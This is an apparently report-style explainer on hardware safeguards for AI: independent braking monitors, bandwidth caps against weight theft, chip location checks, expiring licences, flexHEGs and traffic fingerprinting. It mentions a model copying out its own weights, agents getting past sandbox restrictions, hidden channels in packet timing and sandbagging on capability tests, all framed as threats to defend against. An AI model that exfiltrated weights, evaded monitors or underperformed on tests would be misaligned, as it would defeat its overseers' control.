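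Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability because testing alone cannot show that a system fails rarely enough to be safe. For airliners, the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a single aircraft would take about 115,000 years to fly that long. When conventional engineering gives strong reasons to believe that a component has no dangerous faults, a period of failure-free testing can justify confidence that the component will run without failure for about ten times as long. A braking rule with one formula is simple enough for engineers to have such reasons, but nobody understands a large neural network well enough to have them.

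In a comparison of eight designs, only the four with a conventionally engineered backup offered strong assurance. A second AI system can still be useful as an intermediate layer. Nuclear power stations have a similar layer, a limiting system that is meant to correct problems before an emergency shutdown is needed. In a car, the main network might mistake an obstacle for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A separate AI safety system that identified it only as "an obstacle" could change lanes in good time. If that system failed too, the simple backup would brake hard. The intermediate layer makes hard braking rarer, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that layer.

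### When the monitor has to recognise the scene

The dependability approach works well when a simple instrument can measure the danger. A drone's monitor can use ordinary navigation equipment to keep the drone inside a permitted area, but a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians, junctions and other drivers, which usually requires AI. If the monitor took this information from the network it checks, it would no longer be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task where possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track.

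A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how difficult recognition can be. An Uber self-driving car first detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two several times before settling briefly on a bicycle. It never established where she was going. At 20 metres per second, the 35-metre braking rule would act 1.75 seconds before a collision, almost four seconds after the first detection. A monitor that ignored the labels and treated her as an obstacle might therefore have had time to stop the car, but it would still have needed to predict that she would be in the car's path.

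A monitor could have its own cameras and a different network from the system it monitors, but some scenes are hard for any network to interpret, so both may well miss the same pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could demonstrate in practice that the two fail independently.

A radar monitor avoids this problem but covers fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. They propose using several simple backups, each suited to particular conditions. In traffic, the car could rely on radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras without AI to look further ahead, and slow down when necessary. Engineers would also have to verify the additional component needed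 to recognise the conditions and choose the right backup.

A radar backup is a good last resort for the camera unit, but it doesn't make the network's errors at junctions acceptable. A circuit that blocks excessive doses is a similar last resort for the hospital, and it also fails to catch many of the model's errors.

### What separate hardware adds

A monitor that shares a processor with the network can fail along with it. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes unmanned aircraft with no hardware separation between the monitor and the flight controls. In such a design, an operating system crash could disable both.

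Many car chips include a *safety island*, a small processor with its own memory, clock and power supply. If the main processor freezes or loses power, the island can still read the radar and apply the brakes. The island is usually on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, so severe overheating or physical damage can destroy both.

Engineers can also build the monitor as a circuit in programmable logic, without an operating system or other software. The braking rule needs only a few multiplications and a comparison. If these take 20 clock cycles at 100 million cycles a second, the circuit produces its result in 0.2 microseconds every time. A small verified network could also run as a circuit.

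A *physical interlock*, which is simpler still, makes an action impossible unless some physical condition holds. For example, a switch stops a microwave oven when the door opens. An interlock can't adapt to circumstances, but no software error can override it.

The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International developed CHERI, a way of building processors that limits the memory each piece of code can access. On an ordinary processor, a memory address is just a number, so faulty code can calculate the address of memory it shouldn't access. CHERI replaces addresses with *capabilities*, which also record the start and end of the permitted area and whether the code may read or write there. The processor checks every access, and a hidden tag prevents software from forging a capability. In the camera unit, an entertainment program without a capability for the monitor's settings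 could not change the 35-metre threshold. The monitor is still needed because CHERI doesn't check whether a braking command is sensible.

The delays below are rough estimates for a simple rule, not measurements.

| Arrangement | Added delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor program on the main processor | About a millisecond, sometimes far longer under load | Very little hardware |
| Safety island | Up to about a millisecond | Extra silicon and separately developed software |
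| Programmable logic | Less than a microsecond | Another chip or part of one, and specialist engineers |
| Physical interlock | None if a connection is missing; about 10 milliseconds for a relay | A cheap part, but no flexibility |
| CHERI | Very little, since the check is part of each memory access | Addresses that take up twice the space, and software adapted to use them |

At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels 2 centimetres in a millisecond, so the differences in typical delay hardly matter beside the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need. The longest delay matters much more, because a stall like the 98-millisecond one that NVIDIA's researchers measured would use up almost the whole 2-metre margin. A safety island is probably the best choice for the camera unit, because it avoids such stalls and engineers can still update its rule.

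### Physical limits on outgoing data

Someone could steal a hosted model's weights, or the model might try to copy them out itself. A physical limit on the speed of the outgoing connection makes this slow, and it works without AI or any judgement about what the data mean. Copying one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, through a link capped at one megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, about 93 days.

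*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories from the most capable governments, includes such a cap. Laboratories would keep model weights in isolated areas where hardware limits outgoing connections. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. To reduce traffic, the laboratory could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

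This protection works only if the weights are much larger than all the answers that users need in a day. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 answers a day of 3 kilobytes each. That averages less than 3 kilobits a second, so a cap of 10 kilobits a second would handle the average load, and stealing the weights would take 25 years. But each answer would take 2.4 seconds to send, and if ten doctors asked at once, the last might wait 24 seconds. A public service that sent its users a terabyte of text a day would need a link fast enough to carry the weights out in a day.

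Compression changes this calculation for both the thief and the laboratory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), preliminary work suggests that thieves could compress weights to about one bit per parameter and then retrain the model to repair the damage. A terabyte of 16-bit weights would then take about six days to copy instead of 93. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that ordinary text usually compresses even better than weights, so a laboratory could compress its model's answers and lower the cap.

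*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that the cap must apply to all outgoing connections from every place that stores the weights, including backups. Permitted answers also reveal information about the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that someone who asks enough questions may be able to work out part of the model's design or train an imitation. A cap does almost nothing to protect the hospital's patients, because a 100-kilobyte medical record would pass through a one-megabit-per-second link in 0.8 seconds.

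### What laboratories have deployed

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. It intended to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to steal a model before someone noticed. It did not say whether hardware enforced the limits. If only software did, an intruder who controlled that software might have been able to lift them.

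OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation of its research systems from the internet and from one another, but no cap on outgoing data. OpenAI also uses AI to monitor its models. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, such a monitor lacks strong assurance because it depends on AI.

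A bandwidth cap would give people time to respond to the monitor. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. In that hour, a link running at 10 gigabits per second could carry 4.5 terabytes, enough for four copies of a one-terabyte model. A link capped at 1 megabit per second could carry only 450 megabytes, less than 0.05 per cent of the model.

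In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories got past software restrictions or found gaps in them and reached outside systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gives a partial account. If a test needs no internet access, running it on machines with no physical route to the internet would prevent this kind of failure. Capping outgoing data would not prevent it, because the commands needed to break into a computer can be smaller than a photograph. Hardware also can't stop an agent from misusing a connection it needs for its work, since a simple circuit can't tell a harmful request from a legitimate one.

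### How monitors fail

A monitor can work exactly as its designers intended and still fail because they got the safe set wrong. The 35-metre rule assumes a dry road, and small errors in timing or measurement also matter:

| Condition, at 20 metres per second | Result when the monitor brakes at 35 metres |
|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | The car stops 2 metres short |
| Wet road, with deceleration of 5 metres per second every second | It hits the lorry at 26 miles per hour |
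| Switching takes 0.2 seconds longer than assumed | It hits the lorry at 13 miles per hour |
| The radar overstates the distance by 3 metres | It hits the lorry at 9 miles per hour |

The carmaker could assume a wet road at all times and brake at 50 metres, but on dry roads the monitor would often brake earlier than necessary. A sensor that measures tyre grip would allow a better rule, but it would add another part that could fail.

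Shared sensors are a less obvious weakness. A safety island protects the monitor from a fault in the main processor, but not from mud on a camera that both use. Even separate sensors, such as a radar and a camera, can fail together if they share a power cable. An assessor should therefore trace each measurement from the sensor to the brakes, not just check that there are two processors.

People may switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Suppose the radar wrongly reports an obstacle in one reading per million. At 30 readings a second, the car would brake for no reason about once every nine hours of driving. Waiting for three such readings in a row would remove most isolated errors, but the car would travel another 1.3 metres before braking. Waiting would not prevent false alarms caused by a metal sign above the road, because the sign shows up in every reading.

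The 2017 edition of F3269 told manufacturers to minimise false triggers because they undermine users' confidence. In road tests, a carmaker should therefore count needless braking as carefully as missed obstacles. It could also make the monitor switch back on whenever the car starts, and have the safety island record each time a driver turns the monitor off.

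## Limiting how much computing is done, where and for what

Four kinds of limit can restrict how a data centre's accelerators are used: a cap on the number of operations, a check on the chips' location, a licence that expires, and rules enforced by a second processor beside the accelerator. These limits matter most to regulators and rival states, which may distrust the data centre's owner.

### Counting operations

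A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 63 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If each accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16,384 of them would finish in about 11 days, while the hospital's 128 would take almost four years.

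A regulator who uses this formula still relies on the developer for the parameter and token counts. Hardware could count the operations directly, but its total may differ from the formula's. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate values and recalculate them later, which can raise the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight. The hardware would then count 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations for the same model, so a legal limit has to specify whether repeated calculations count.

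The count also has to cover every cluster used to train a model. If a developer does 6 × 10²⁴ operations on one cluster, moves the weights and does another 6 × 10²⁴ elsewhere, each cluster stays below the EU threshold while the model exceeds it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining signed claims from many devices into one statement, for example that a model's training used less than a given total. The developer would not have to reveal the exact figure.

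Even an accurate total is a poor guide to what the model can do. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of new text takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the hospital's 128 accelerators could finish in 14 minutes. That might be enough to weaken a model's safeguards, yet it is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the threshold. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that such totals cannot show whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that someone must separately establish whether a numerical limit reduces the danger it targets.

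### Checking where a chip is

Satellite navigation works poorly for locating accelerators. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and that false signals can mislead a receiver. The main alternative uses *landmark servers* at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with its own key, and the landmark times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light,

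greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer because radio links can carry signals at almost the full speed of light.

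Suppose a buyer has promised to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but it could be in Jakarta or Bangkok. More landmarks would narrow the area, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method's precision as relatively low.

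A slow reply shows little about where a chip is, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have added a delay. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply also adds 150 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which it could be. A checker can't safely subtract the signing time without knowing the shortest time the chip needs to sign.

The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since another machine with a copy of the key could answer from the approved country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them instead. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

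The hospital could use reply times to check which country a server is in, but it would need an inspector to confirm the building. Confirming that the server is within one kilometre of a landmark would require a reply in less than 7 microseconds, and ordinary network equipment can add more delay than that.

Timing also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore recommends combining timing with other checks. It rates both timing and on-site inspection as highly effective, video inspection as moderately effective and shipping documents as weak. An auditor could also require the owner to send back a randomly chosen chip at short notice.

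Inspections can fail too. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number labels after shipping the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works. One such test would be to request a signed reply from each chip.

### Licences that expire

A location check detects a missing chip but doesn't stop it working. An expiring licence could, even if the chip never contacts its maker again:

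1. The manufacturer or a regulator signs a message that names one chip and gives it an allowance, such as 90 days or a fixed number of operations.
2. The chip checks the signature and its own identity, and rejects any licence it has already used.
3. The chip counts down the allowance and stops when it reaches zero.
4. The owner applies for another licence, and the issuer can first ask for evidence such as a location check.

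This is called an *offline licence* because the message can arrive by any route, including a memory stick. Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware might add such a scheme to existing accelerators, and that renewal would depend on evidence that the owner had kept to the agreed uses.

The length of a licence limits how much computing a thief could do. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 stolen accelerators with new 90-day licences could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, almost enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model. With 30-day licences, they could perform a third as many. But shorter licences create more work for the issuer and more chances for an honest owner's machines to stop by mistake. The hospital would want its renewals to arrive well before the old licences expired, and its 16 servers to have different expiry dates.

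The chip also needs a counter that the owner can't reset. A limit on the number of operations requires only a reliable count, but a limit in days requires a trustworthy clock that keeps running when the power is off. Both kinds of limit depend on firmware that the owner can't replace with an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's current protection against such replacement is probably too weak, so a secure scheme might require new chips.

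A licence alone controls whether a chip runs but not what it runs. It would also be a bad idea for the camera unit, because a car parked for four months would have no automatic braking.

### Rules enforced beside the accelerator

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would combine the first three limits with more detailed rules. The accelerator and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with the guarantee processor, a separate chip that checks what goes in and out. Petrie and colleagues give several examples of rules it could enforce:

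- The accelerator may work only with a limited number of others, which restricts the size of any training run.
- Weights may leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, and only approved devices can decrypt them.
- Training above a certain size may continue only if the model passes regular tests.

The rules could come from the chip's owner, a regulator or several governments acting together. Guarantee processors might have to block the accelerator unless they install a firmware update every three months, which would make each update a kind of licence. Test-based rules are the least certain, since a developer could train a model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call that a very difficult open problem.

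An enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it is enough for checking what a chip did in the past. But the enclosure must respond to tampering if it is to enforce a promise about the future, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator. On detecting tampering, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

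Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding such controls:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build them into the chip or circuit board | Best security and fullest access to the accelerator's data | Needs the manufacturer's help and cannot be added to existing chips |
| Attach a device to existing accelerators | Faster, and less dependent on the manufacturer | Easier for an owner to detach |
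| Change the firmware | Fast, and secure boot rejects unsigned versions | The manufacturer must sign it, and physical attacks can defeat secure boot |
| Run software on the host computer | Fastest, and open to other companies | Relies on the limited security already in the machine |

Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which built-in hardware could not achieve. They estimated that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the change would have taken until between 2029 and 2033. For a quicker start, Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network card, which already handles the data passing between an accelerator and other machines.

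Nobody appears to have published tests of a complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use from outside the accelerator, and some companies are developing software that records how a model was trained. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules.

### The case for separate verification hardware

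*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, is more cautious about relying on the accelerator. It describes six largely independent layers of verification:

- **Inside the chip:** security features such as secure boot and confidential computing.
- **Outside the chip:** devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use.
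- **Through people:** whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that on-chip features give the clearest view of what a chip is doing. But an accelerator's design is huge, mostly secret and made for speed, and the states relying on it may not trust its supplier. Its security features will probably still have flaws that a government could exploit, and fixing them may mean replacing the chips. A separate device can be simpler and designed with security as the priority. Engineers could also attach some versions to accelerators already in use.

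The RAND study classes flexHEGs as a form of network interception, so its disagreement with flexHEG's supporters is narrower than it looks. Both sides want a small, open device to do the checking, and they differ more over how much to rely on any one device. According to the study, owners will probably be able to get round both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. It rates whistleblowers and interviews as closer to ready, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

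### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

A design published in 2026 tries to avoid any digital chip that both sides must trust. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. His design gives each side its own equipment and makes the results agree:

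1. Devices on every cable in or out of a group of accelerators record the traffic and calculate hashes of it.
2. The hashes go to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. A glass splitter copies the outgoing signal to the operator, who can check that the device is sending nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside an isolated room in its own data centre.
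4. Separate computers trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party each repeat the calculation and check it against the agreed rules.
5. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The computers that do the checking can use fast, untrusted accelerators. A small trusted device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so the accelerator can't just copy it.

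*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the recording device in more detail. An operator might hide messages in the timing of data packets or in fields that network software normally fills with arbitrary numbers, so the device evens out the timing and replaces those numbers with random ones that both sides helped generate.

The records could be large. Services that send an answer one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. A company generating a trillion tokens a day would therefore have to store about 200 terabytes of packaging for each day the agreement covered, or be able to reproduce it exactly.

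Recording outside traffic makes it hard to get the results of a secret calculation out of the building, provided that inspectors also control radio signals, power lines and people entering, but it doesn't stop the calculation itself. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, leaking the 70-billion-parameter model would take just over two years even at one bit per parameter, but leaking a short answer would take seconds.

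Accidental hardware faults would also cause mismatches. At Meta's rate of one device in a thousand, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would contain about 100 that sometimes make undetected errors. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, because a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The operator could cheat without consequences if the verifier excused every mismatch as a fault.

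Most of this remains a plan. Cankaya presents his paper as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. He wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The engineering company Amodo has published laboratory notes on such a device in *Network Traffic Hashing*, along with early experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way outsiders can check. The closest existing device for cleaning up traffic is a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has built the more secure fixed circuit that the design requires.

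A simpler device, which is further along, limits the speed of the connections between groups of accelerators, so that they can run a large model to answer questions but can't easily train one together. Suppose the groups must exchange a 16-bit adjustment for each of 70 billion parameters after every training step. Over a link capped at one gigabit a second, each exchange would take about 19 minutes, while sending a 3-kilobyte answer would take 24 microseconds. Training on 15 trillion tokens, with 16 million in each step, would require 33 years of exchanges.

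*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on real accelerators in which such limits separated training from inference, and Amodo has built a prototype using programmable network cards. However, developers can weaken the effect of these limits by changing how they train. If the groups exchanged adjustments only once every 500 steps, the 33 years would shrink to 24 days, though the model might learn less well.

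### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

Location checks are closer to use than any of the other limits because of export control. American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers diverting advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

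The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", but it might not require changes to the chips themselves. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the fair point that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

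The timetable is also slow. The department would have a year from enactment to impose the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not face the stronger requirements until the end of 2030.

NVIDIA is acting before the law requires it to. Eastland reports that *neoclouds* (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States will have to run NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence program, which can show American government auditors where the processors are. The audits' reliability will depend on whether a dishonest operator can alter the software or its reports.

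### Backdoors, cost and privacy

Supporters of location checks argue that export controls achieve little if nobody knows where the chips go. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Act's sponsors point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a congressional committee accused of developing its model with restricted NVIDIA chips. Some also think verification could allow more chip sales abroad, because a government that could check how buyers used the chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

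Chip makers object most strongly to anything that could act as a *backdoor* (a hidden way into a chip) or a *kill switch* (a way to disable it remotely). NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. The fund describes this as a ban on such features, but the quoted clause only prevents the Act from being used to require them, so a manufacturer could still add them.

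That clause answers the objection to location checks better than the objection to licences or flexHEGs, because both are designed to stop a chip in some circumstances. Anyone who took control of the licensing office could shut down a country's data centres by refusing renewals. Supporters of flexHEGs reply that the design would be public and that each update could require approval from several parties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends approval by several parties for any mechanism that can enforce rules as well as check them.

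In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that nothing was in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Engineers have demonstrated timed, signed replies on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The basic method therefore works, but a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well it resists a dishonest one.

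Cost is a weaker objection to location checks than to new hardware. Avellar and Grunewald expect timing-based checks to be fairly cheap because they use a feature that modern accelerators already have. The committee tried to limit the burden on companies by accepting existing business practices as security mechanisms and letting the Commerce Department waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness. A flexHEG, by contrast, would add a processor and an enclosure to every accelerator or group of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might tolerate a cost increase of up to 20 per cent if the project had high-level support, but much less in ordinary circumstances. This figure is a target for designers rather than an estimate of the hardware's cost.

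China, as a buyer, has raised the same fear of backdoors. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. A clause in an American law is unlikely to settle that concern, because Chinese engineers still couldn't inspect all the firmware. Flexible guarantees would offer them an open design, though they would also have to trust the factory. Cankaya's system goes further by letting each country check the results on its own computers, but both must accept inspectors and monitoring equipment in their data centres.

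Privacy is a concern for every method that examines what a chip computes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. Its proposed safeguards include checking only uses that involve thousands of chips for months and releasing as little information as possible. A location check reveals much less, because it shows only which chip replied and roughly how far it is from the landmark.

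Traffic recording would be a problem for the hospital, whose questions reach the model through an encrypted connection that the hosting company cannot read. For such connections, Cankaya and colleagues would record the encrypted data and have the operator store the keys, so that the checking computers could read a sample later. But the operator is the hosting company, which could use the keys to read patients' records. The hospital could keep the keys itself and release them only to the isolated room, or the agreement could exempt small medical systems. An exemption would need its own check, because an operator could label other work as medical.

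### Paying for the missing hardware

IFP doubts that companies will develop flexible guarantees quickly on their own, because no firm has the right combination of skills, money and incentives. It proposes a three-year public research programme with a budget of about $30 million, run either in the style of DARPA or by a non-profit set up for the purpose. The team would work in the open and demonstrate a prototype under realistic conditions, and industry would then turn it into a product. The proposal's author also helped write the flexHEG reports, so the budget estimate comes from an advocate of the technology.

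If the programme began in early 2027 and kept to schedule, the prototype would be ready in early 2030. By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, it would then take another 3.7 to 7.9 years before most frontier AI work ran on chips with the hardware built in. A device that attaches to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, which is a good reason for the programme to start with one.

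## Making decisions explainable with the help of hardware

A doctor deciding whether to accept a dose suggested by an AI system needs an explanation, which limits on computing power and location don't provide. Hardware can help by calculating the explanation faster, recording a neural network's internal values, or running a model whose rules people can read. None of these guarantees that the explanation is accurate or improves decisions.

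### Why an explanation takes many runs

*Attribution* methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Many use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. A program treats the parts of the input as the players, adds them in every possible order, and averages the change each part causes in the output.

Suppose the camera network gives a braking score of 0.10 when the program blurs out a pedestrian and 0.90 when the whole pedestrian is visible. It gives 0.60 when only the torso is visible, 0.40 for only the legs and 0.10 for only the shadow. The torso and legs together give 0.90. The torso and shadow together give 0.60, as do the legs and shadow.

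| Order of adding | Torso adds | Legs add | Shadow adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso, legs, shadow | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Torso, shadow, legs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Legs, torso, shadow | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Legs, shadow, torso | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Shadow, torso, legs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Shadow, legs, torso | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to 0.80, the full rise in the score. The program had to run the network eight times, once for each combination of parts, and every extra part doubles the number of runs. With 20 parts it would need more than a million runs, which would take about 35 minutes at 2 milliseconds each.

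*Verified SHAP* (2026) describes exact calculation as impractical for most networks, so it uses network verification tools to calculate upper and lower limits on the exact values. Programs usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations instead. *TabPFN-3* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, reports timings for 1,024 combinations. Keeping intermediate results in memory made the estimates faster by orders of magnitude, because the runs share much of their work.

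*Integrated gradients*, another common method, starts from a blank image and fades in the real one in small steps. At each step the program calculates the *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Then

score of a pixel = (its value − its blank value) × average gradient over all the steps

Averaging the gradient matters because a network's output often stops rising once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an output equals an input until both reach 1 and then stays at 1, and the actual input is 4. The gradient at 4 is zero, so using it alone would give the input a score of zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Along the path from 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, so the average is 0.25 and the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which matches the change in the output.

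The choice of blank image also affects the result. If the blank image is black, every black pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it. A heatmap of a pedestrian in black clothes could therefore leave out most of the pedestrian.

### Faster explanations

Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) report in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* that integrated gradients typically takes 200 to 1,000 steps and 50 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary run. In one of their examples, the network's confidence reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and ended at 0.89, so most of the later steps added little. They concentrated the steps where the confidence changed fastest, which made explanations of an image classifier 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than with evenly spaced steps on an NVIDIA TITAN Xp GPU.

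Bhat and Raychowdhury checked accuracy by comparing the sum of the scores with the total change in the output. This check can reveal calculation errors, but scores with the right total can still credit the wrong pixels.

A specialised chip can also help. In *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Pan and Mishra (2023) rewrote attribution methods as matrix operations and ran them on an Intel processor, an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti GPU and Google's TPU, an accelerator for neural networks. The table shows the average time in seconds to explain ten inputs.

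| Method | Network and task | Processor | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | VGG19, image classification | 580.2 | 77.1 | 18.3 |
| Shapley values | ResNet50, malware detection | 50.1 | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | VGG19, image classification | 443.1 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet50, malware detection | 17.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

By the times reported in the paper, the TPU was 13 to 98 times as fast as the processor and 2 to 4 times as fast as the GPU. Some of the paper's stated speed-ups don't match these times. For example, the paper lists one as 25.7 when the times give 98. The GPU comparison also favours the TPU system, which had 128 cores, while the GPU system had a single graphics card. Pan and Mishra showed that the explanations looked sensible, such as one that highlighted a cat's face and ear, but a person would pick out those features whether or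 not the network had used them.

Saving energy can make an explanation worse. In *ApproXAI*, Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025) replaced exact multiplication with an approximate version. By their estimates, this roughly halved the power needed, with almost no change in speed. They then compared heatmaps of one image at several levels of precision. The lowest level picked out the important features, the next suppressed them, a middle level highlighted irrelevant ones, and a higher level worked well again. They describe the most precise version as correlating well with the expected result, but they report a correlation of 0.0246, which is close to zero.

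Simpler explanation methods are faster but have weaker guarantees. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) compared three ways to explain why a program had flagged part of a chip's design as suspicious. A gradient estimate took 0.16 milliseconds, Shapley values took 1.10 and LIME took 24.4. Unlike Shapley values, the gradient estimate doesn't guarantee that the scores sum to the difference between the program's output and a baseline. The paper suggests using gradients to screen everything and Shapley values for whatever the screening flags.

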